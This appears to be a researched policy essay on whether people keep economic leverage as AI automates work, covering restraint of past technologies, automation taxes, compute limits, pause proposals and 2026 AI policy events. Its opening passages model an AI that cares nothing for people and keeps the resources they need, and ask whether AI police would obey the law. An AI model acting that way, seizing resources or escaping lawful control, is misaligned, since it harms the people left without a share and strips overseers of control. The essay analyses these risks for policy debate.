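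Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive when people use them, so that people need only 10% of the resources. If the AI would lose 5% of its output without people's help, and they could destroy another 3%, their leverage is 8%, which is less than the 10% they need. If resources became 20 times as productive, people would need only 5%, and 8% might be enough. Growth therefore reduces the share that people need. But if they have no leverage, an AI that doesn't care about them has no reason to leave them even a tiny share.

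The same reasoning applies if AI remains a tool and the other side is the people who control it. A law that fines AI companies for breaking their promises adds to γ, as long as someone can make them pay. If AI police enforce the law, people's safety depends on whether those police obey it. Mohseni concludes that law moves the problem to whoever enforces it, which is also true of human police. People control human police partly because officers have families and neighbours among the public.

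His result also assumes that the AI, or its owners, would take everything they could get. Most rich people today don't try to starve the poor, and even a little concern for others could be enough to keep people alive if supporting them took few resources and the owners' wants were limited. The model is more worrying if an AI's goals have no limit, because the AI could always find another use for the land.

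People also have leverage only if the AI can't get what they supply from someone else. If several groups of people can supply the same thing, each has to undercut the others. A small group that controlled the supply of chips could do very well, and everyone else would depend on how that group treated them.

### Could AI defend the people it serves?

Davidson suggests that everyone could have an AI that represents their political interests. In the imaginary country, such an AI could read a 3,000-page budget overnight and warn a resident that page 2,140 cuts her payment. Kulveit and colleagues also want researchers to develop such AI delegates, so the two sides agree more on this than on other points.

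The warning helps only if the resident wants to hear it and can act on it. Davidson himself describes a future in which people prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the risks, and companies sell it to them. Those with honest advisers become a shrinking minority. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* argues that people who let someone else handle everything for convenience gradually stop using the power they have. Union members who once met and organised, for example, may now just pay a monthly fee.

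People's influence also depends on whose AI is stronger. A resident's AI adviser might be as clever as an AI company's, but the company could afford to run a million copies. Voting reduces this advantage because the copies can't vote.

### Would competition punish countries that look after people?

Once citizens add nothing to a state's strength, a state that neglects them can spend more on AI and weapons than a rival that looks after its people. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the most powerful economies could end up being those where people have the least influence.

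The cost of paying people may be too small to matter much. The payments in the example take up 10% of output, but they would fall to 1% if output grew another tenfold and the payments stayed the same. Few countries would lose a war because a rival had 1% more to spend. The cost would be larger if people wanted their incomes to keep pace with the economy, or if they occupied land that a rival country would use for power stations. Keeping people in charge of defence could weaken a country far more than paying them would.

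Davidson thinks a few leading states and companies could agree to limit such competition. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied, less hopefully, that leaders might accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a century and then let their AI do as it pleases.

People might also fight back long before that. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes matters worse, as if society would slide towards disaster without serious opposition. In the imaginary country, workers earned $300 billion, or $30,000 per resident, but the payments that replaced their wages are only $20,000 per resident. Many residents would surely protest, especially as the country has become four times richer. Their best chance would be early on, while the police are still human and companies still need some staff.

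### When full automation could be good for people

Some people would welcome a world where their work isn't needed. Davidson argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that handing decisions to AI that pursues their goals could give them more control over their lives, much as a good lawyer gives her client more control over a lawsuit. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Mohseni cites, thinks people could live on the income from what they own, as retired people do, if people and AI accept the same laws.

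There could easily be enough money. The imaginary country would need only 15% of its new output to pay every resident the $30,000 that wages used to provide. If a public fund owned half of the economy and received half of all income, it could pay everyone $100,000 a year, less whatever it reinvested. Nobody would have to clean offices at night or stay with a cruel boss to pay the rent.

Residents would be safer owning shares in the fund than relying on a yearly payment, because a government can cut a payment in one budget but would have to seize the shares to take them away. Residents would still need courts that protected the shares and AI that obeyed the courts. Mohseni advises making these arrangements while people can still stop the change, since a promise from someone who no longer needs them may be worth little. Norway's experience also suggests building the institutions before the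 money arrives.

Kulveit and colleagues would still see a loss if people became richer but could no longer decide what the economy was for. Supporters of full automation can answer that most people already have little say in that. A resident who received $100,000 a year and could vote to change how AI ran the country would have lost only her job. If she couldn't remove the government that paid her, she would depend on it choosing to continue the payments.

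## Can the pace or direction of innovation be changed?

People have changed the pace and direction of innovation many times, mostly when the technology they gave up offered little or had a substitute. AI that replaces workers could offer a great deal, so a ban on it would be hard to sustain. Taxes and public spending could still change which tools companies build. A lasting slowdown would need an agreement whose members can check each other's compliance.

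### Seven attempts at restraint

| Technology | Advantage given up | Substitutes | Could others see cheating? | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Small and slow | Other ways to have children | Sometimes | Nearly 30 years so far |
| Supersonic airliners over US land | A few hours per flight | Ordinary jets | Yes, and hear it | 52 years |
| Nuclear power | Moderate | Coal, gas, later wind and solar | Yes | Decades, in some countries |
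| Biological weapons | Small for states with other weapons | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Rarely | Over 50 years, with serious cheating |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large | An ally's protection, for some | Often | Failed in nine countries, held in the rest |
| British textile machinery (export ban) | Large for the buyers | Poorer machines | Rarely | Designs leaked within years |
| Strong encryption (US limits) | Large | None as good | Hardly ever | Less than a decade |

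Human cloning is the easiest technology to restrain because a country that allowed it would wait twenty years for its first cloned adult, who would be much like any other adult. Scottish scientists announced Dolly the sheep in 1997 and Chinese scientists reported cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody has credibly shown a cloned baby.

Countries can keep to a ban even when one of them cheats, if the cheater doesn't gain much. The 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons included no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The United States had already given up its own germ weapons and did not go back to them, because it had nuclear weapons and germs are unreliable on a battlefield.

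The bans on exporting machinery and encryption failed because people could carry the valuable part in their heads or on a disk. Samuel Slater, an English mill worker, memorised the design of a spinning machine, sailed to America in 1789 and had a mill running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. Britain still kept its ban on exporting such machines until 1843. Two centuries after Slater, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program that quickly spread abroad. He later published its source code as a printed book, since US export rules didn't cover books.

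In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but more than sixty years later only nine do. Japan and Germany could surely build them, but they rely on American protection instead, and inspectors check their nuclear material. So restraint can work even for an extremely powerful technology, at least among countries that get something in return, although Barnett and colleagues treat nuclear weapons as proof that nobody can stop a technology with a unique advantage. Protection isn't always enough, since Britain and France built their own bombs when they were already American allies.

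### What the pattern implies for AI

Seven hand-picked cases can't prove a rule, but they suggest that the size of the advantage matters most. In that respect, AI looks more like nuclear weapons than like Concorde. Giving up supersonic flights meant longer journeys, whereas a country that gave up AI able to do most research might fall behind in everything else.

For some purposes, a narrow AI program can replace a general agent. A hospital that wants to catch more tumours can buy a program that only reads scans instead of an agent that could also run the billing department. Society could therefore refuse some kinds of AI without giving up all the benefits. Refusing general agents gets harder if they read scans better and cost less.

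Some parts of AI development are also easier to hide than others. The largest training runs are hard to hide because they need huge numbers of chips and a power station's worth of electricity. A better algorithm can be carried in someone's head, as Slater carried the design of his spinning machine, and a finished model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. I therefore expect limits on large data centres to hold better than limits on ideas, and limits on models already released to hardly hold at all.

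### How solar power became cheap

Renewable energy is the best example of people changing the direction of technology without banning anything. Drago, who argued against Barnett and colleagues' determinism, points out that wind and solar power were once far too expensive to compete with coal. Governments subsidised them, engineers improved them, and they can now compete on cost.

The subsidies worked through a learning curve. The price of solar panels has tended to fall by about 20% each time the total number ever made doubles. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price by 89% (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11). Early buyers paid too much for their electricity, but their purchases made panels cheaper for everybody else. Once solar power was cheap, competition helped to spread it, and governments no longer had to persuade power companies to accept higher costs.

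Drago overstates the result when he puts renewables at close to half of all electricity. Their share worldwide was about a third in 2024, and coal use hit a record that year. The subsidies created a good alternative, but they didn't make people stop using the old technology. Something similar could happen with work if a government paid for excellent tools for aircraft mechanics, since airlines might buy both the tools and robot mechanics.

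Solar power also took a long time to become cheap. American engineers built the first practical solar cell in 1954, and prices didn't fall far enough until the 2010s. People hoping to redirect AI before machines can do most jobs may have a tenth of that time.

### Differential technological development

The general version of this strategy is *differential technological development*, which means speeding up technologies that protect or assist people relative to those that endanger or replace them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in 2002. It doesn't require anyone to stop a dangerous technology forever. Suppose a cheap way to engineer viruses will arrive in 10 years and a reliable way to filter them out of indoor air in 13. The world would then be without that protection for three years. If governments brought the filters forward by four years, they would arrive a year before the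 engineered viruses, even if nobody delayed the viruses.

Drago gives two examples of people deliberately making a technology arrive sooner. The American government reached the Moon long before any market would have paid for the trip. Early AI development also benefited from choices that weren't the most profitable, such as Google's decision to publish the design behind today's language models and the donations that funded OpenAI's start as a non-profit.

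These examples show that people can speed up a technology, but they are weaker evidence that people can choose what comes next. OpenAI's founders said they wanted AI to benefit everyone, but the company's success with ChatGPT drew rivals into a competition that now worries many of the same people. The main objection to differential development is that putting technologies in a better order requires knowing what each will lead to, and inventors are often wrong about that.

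The same technology can also serve opposite purposes. Acemoglu and colleagues describe Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant that tells cleaners which product will remove a stain, shows them how to use it and checks the finished job through a camera. Amazon's Flex app manages delivery drivers, monitors them and can end their employment. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that there is little technical difference between the two. A government subsidy for the first app might therefore also pay for the second. The employers differ in whether they want to make workers more capable or to control them, and Acemoglu and colleagues can't predict which use will prevail.

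Controlling who gets a technology first is sometimes easier than controlling what people invent. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model very good at finding security flaws in software. According to WTOP News' *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026), the company gave access only to a small group of partners, such as banks and technology companies, and added 150 organisations in June. Limiting access gave defenders time to repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool, but the head start lasts only until a less careful developer catches up.

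Some of the most useful technologies to speed up may be those that make it possible to slow down other technologies. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that became necessary. A reliable way to check what a rival's chips are doing would be a good candidate, because it would remove one of the main excuses for not making an agreement.

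### Nine ways to favour tools that need people

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine policies to steer AI towards making workers' skills more valuable.

| Policy | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Health care and education | Use public money to create demand for AI that supports nurses and teachers |
| Expertise in government | Hire people who can advise agencies on AI |
| Research grants | Fund AI that works well with people |
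| Competitions | Award money to the best results instead of ordering a fixed design |
| Tax code | Tax hiring and training about as much as machines and software |
| Antitrust | Give start-ups room to sell something other than automation |
| Worker voice | Let workers help to set the rules for AI in their jobs |
| "Expertise theft" | Give people more rights over work that companies use to train AI |
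| Occupational licences | Let nurses or paralegals do more when AI helps them |

Public spending is probably the strongest of these influences on innovation. The US spent $4.9 trillion on health care in 2023, and government insurance programmes paid 43% of it. Governments also pay 92% of the cost of American schools. They have used their spending power to spread technology before. After a 2009 law rewarded hospitals for keeping electronic records and penalised those that didn't, the share with such records rose from about 10% to nearly 100% in less than a decade. This is strong evidence that governments can get hospitals to adopt a technology, but weaker evidence that they can pick one that keeps nurses necessary.

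The federal government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, which Acemoglu and colleagues think is enough to make a difference. But industry hired almost 70% of new American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004, so most of the people whose choices matter work in industry. According to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026), Acemoglu said that government couldn't do the job alone and that researchers in the industry would have to change their priorities.

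Gans, who found these policies hard to connect to any market failure, has a point about several of them. Looser occupational licensing would let nurses do some of doctors' work, which is good for patients and nurses, but Acemoglu and colleagues themselves classify the effect of such changes on workers as a whole as uncertain. AEI (2026), a think tank that favours free markets, adds that a technology's effect on jobs depends on millions of business decisions, which a plan made in Washington can't guide neatly.

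The tax proposal survives this criticism best, because the government already steers companies towards automation through uneven taxes. In the earlier example, those taxes led a company to spend $110 on machinery for a task that a worker would have done for $100 in wages. With a 15% tax on both, the worker would cost $115 and the machine $126.50, so she would keep the job. A legislator can stop subsidising the more expensive option without predicting the future of AI. But if the machine's price fell to $60, it would cost $69 after tax and the company would replace her anyway. Equal taxes remove a bias towards automation, but they can't keep people necessary once machines are much cheaper.

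### Taxing automation

A tax on automation would go further by making firms pay for the sales that their layoffs cost other firms. With five firms in the earlier example, the ideal tax was 28% of a wage for each automated task, which reduced automation from 63% of tasks to 35%.

Taxing automation would require someone to count the tasks that have been automated. If an insurer buys an AI system and dismisses 50 clerks, an inspector can see roughly what happened. A new insurer that never hired any clerks has no dismissals to count, although it has automated just as much. The inspector might also struggle to tell a tool that replaces mechanics from one that assists them, since both appear in the accounts as AI software. A tax that failed to separate the two could discourage the assistive tools that Acemoglu and colleagues want.

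Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, accept that measurement is difficult in practice but think a tax authority could be accurate enough because, unlike a rival firm, it can demand reports, examine payrolls and audit what companies buy. They also show that even a rough tax would help, because the loss from too much automation grows with the square of the excess. In their model with five firms, a tax of 0.14 would remove half of the excess automation and recover three quarters of the lost profit, provided the government returned the revenue.

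By the same arithmetic, a tax of 0.56, twice the ideal, would reduce automation to 7% of tasks and leave firms no better off than with no tax. If the revenue paid for retraining that raised the share of lost income workers recovered from 30% to 60%, the ideal tax would fall from 0.28 to 0.16. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore hope the tax would be temporary.

An automation tax changes the competitive pressure because it reduces how much each taxed firm loses by holding back from automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest also taxing imports, as some governments do for carbon, to stop companies from moving automated work abroad. But inspectors would then have to work out how much of a foreign company's service was automated.

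### Licences and limits on computing power

Licensing would affect pace more directly. A government could forbid developers to train or release a powerful model until they had shown that it was safe, much as drug companies must test a medicine before selling it. No company could then get ahead of its domestic rivals by skipping the tests. Licensing would also add costs that large companies can bear more easily than small ones, so it could protect large companies from competition even though it was meant to restrain them.

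The United States has chosen not to slow AI development. In May 2026, President Trump postponed an order on vetting new AI models because he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China, WTOP News reports. The order he signed in June invites developers to show the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* notes that the order explicitly rules out a licensing system. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, praised the shorter period because companies could take part without delaying their releases. The review may find dangerous flaws, but it is designed not to slow development.

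A limit on computing power would be easier to enforce than most rules about AI. Governments could agree on a maximum number of operations for training a model, then track advanced chips and inspect the data centres that hold them.

Better algorithms would weaken the limit on computing power every year. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that they make training six times as efficient annually. At that rate, after two years developers could use the permitted computing power to achieve what would have taken 36 times as much at the start. At the older estimate of three times a year, the figure would be nine times. To hold AI at the same level, governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research into algorithms too. Lowering the limit would eventually bring ordinary computing facilities under the rules, and research is much harder to inspect than a data centre. Progress in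 algorithms would probably slow if nobody could test them at scale, but it's hard to say by how much.

### Could everyone pause together?

Anthropic argued in June for an option to slow or temporarily stop the development of the most advanced AI. It didn't offer to stop alone, and in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development* it warns that its rivals would then race ahead. This fits Gan's calculation that one cautious laboratory achieves only about a quarter of the safety of a common rule. According to Quartz (2026), the company's conditions are that several leading laboratories in several countries stop on the same terms, and that each can verify that the others have stopped.

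This is a reasonable description of what a pause would need, but it also suits a company that would rather not pause first. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*) that he didn't think the call was genuine and that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown. He said Elon Musk would never slow down, so he didn't even need to mention China.

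Three months later, Musk publicly agreed that AI companies should slow down, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, blamed commercial incentives for a race to the bottom in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Sam Altman of OpenAI also agreed and promised to give independent evaluators the same sort of access as employees, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was supportive too. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

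One would expect rivals to agree if they were caught in a race that none of them liked, but agreeing doesn't commit them to anything. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players can sincerely say that they would prefer joint restraint and then both defect. Giving evaluators access would be more useful than the endorsements if it let each company see what the others were doing.

### What delay costs

A pause in AI development would cause some deaths by delaying new medicines, although nobody could identify the victims. Suppose that faster AI progress would produce medicines that save two million lives a year, and a pause delays them all by two years. Four million more people would die. If the pause also reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people by 0.05 percentage points, it would save four million lives on average, which would offset those deaths. Someone who thinks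 a pause would reduce the risk by a full percentage point should therefore support it, and someone who thinks the danger is imaginary should strongly oppose it. IGP (2026), the Internet Governance Project's blog, is close to the second view and disputes the claim that AI that improves its own software will become all-powerful.

The case for pausing innovation is weaker when the goal is to keep people necessary than when it is to prevent a catastrophe. A pause would give workers time to save and retrain, but faster growth could also help them if the government actually used some of the added wealth to support them.

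A rival might carry on during a pause. If American laboratories were eight months ahead of Chinese ones and stopped for a year while China continued at the same pace, they would restart four months behind. A six-month pause would leave them two months ahead. Chip factories might also keep producing during the pause. If the stock of AI chips doubled every year, developers would have four times as much computing power after a two-year pause, and they could quickly make part of the progress they had postponed.

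### Where things stood in December 2026

Economists have so far called for action without agreeing on which action. In July, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel prize winners, signed a four-sentence statement, "We Must Act Now". ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that the signatories want incentives and institutions that steer AI towards complementing people. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who signed it, added that societies should decide the matter democratically instead of leaving it to market forces. The statement has the right aim but does not commit its signatories to a tax, a subsidy or a limit, which may be why so many people could sign it.

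Six companies signed a White House accord in September, and in December they set dates for its commitments. By 31 December each is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also sets no common method for testing models. Trump called the accord morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

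The accord slightly reduces competitive pressure, since a company that pays for an auditor knows that five rivals have promised to do the same. But it doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, and it covers dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, so a company could comply while building AI to replace every mechanic in the country.

A lawsuit could do much more if it succeeded. Claims Journal reported in November that Public Citizen and other non-profits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the dangers of their own technology. An order against all five would mean that none had to stop before the others. It wouldn't bind a laboratory in China, and the companies would certainly point this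 out in their defence.

Only the talks between the United States and China address competition between the two states. After a summit in September, the US announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details. According to Voice of America, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said more specifically that both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions made with AI. If both sides kept such a promise, it would preserve one role for people in the field where competition most threatens that role. Neither government put it in a written statement after the talks, and neither has explained how it would check whether a human or a machine had made a military decision.
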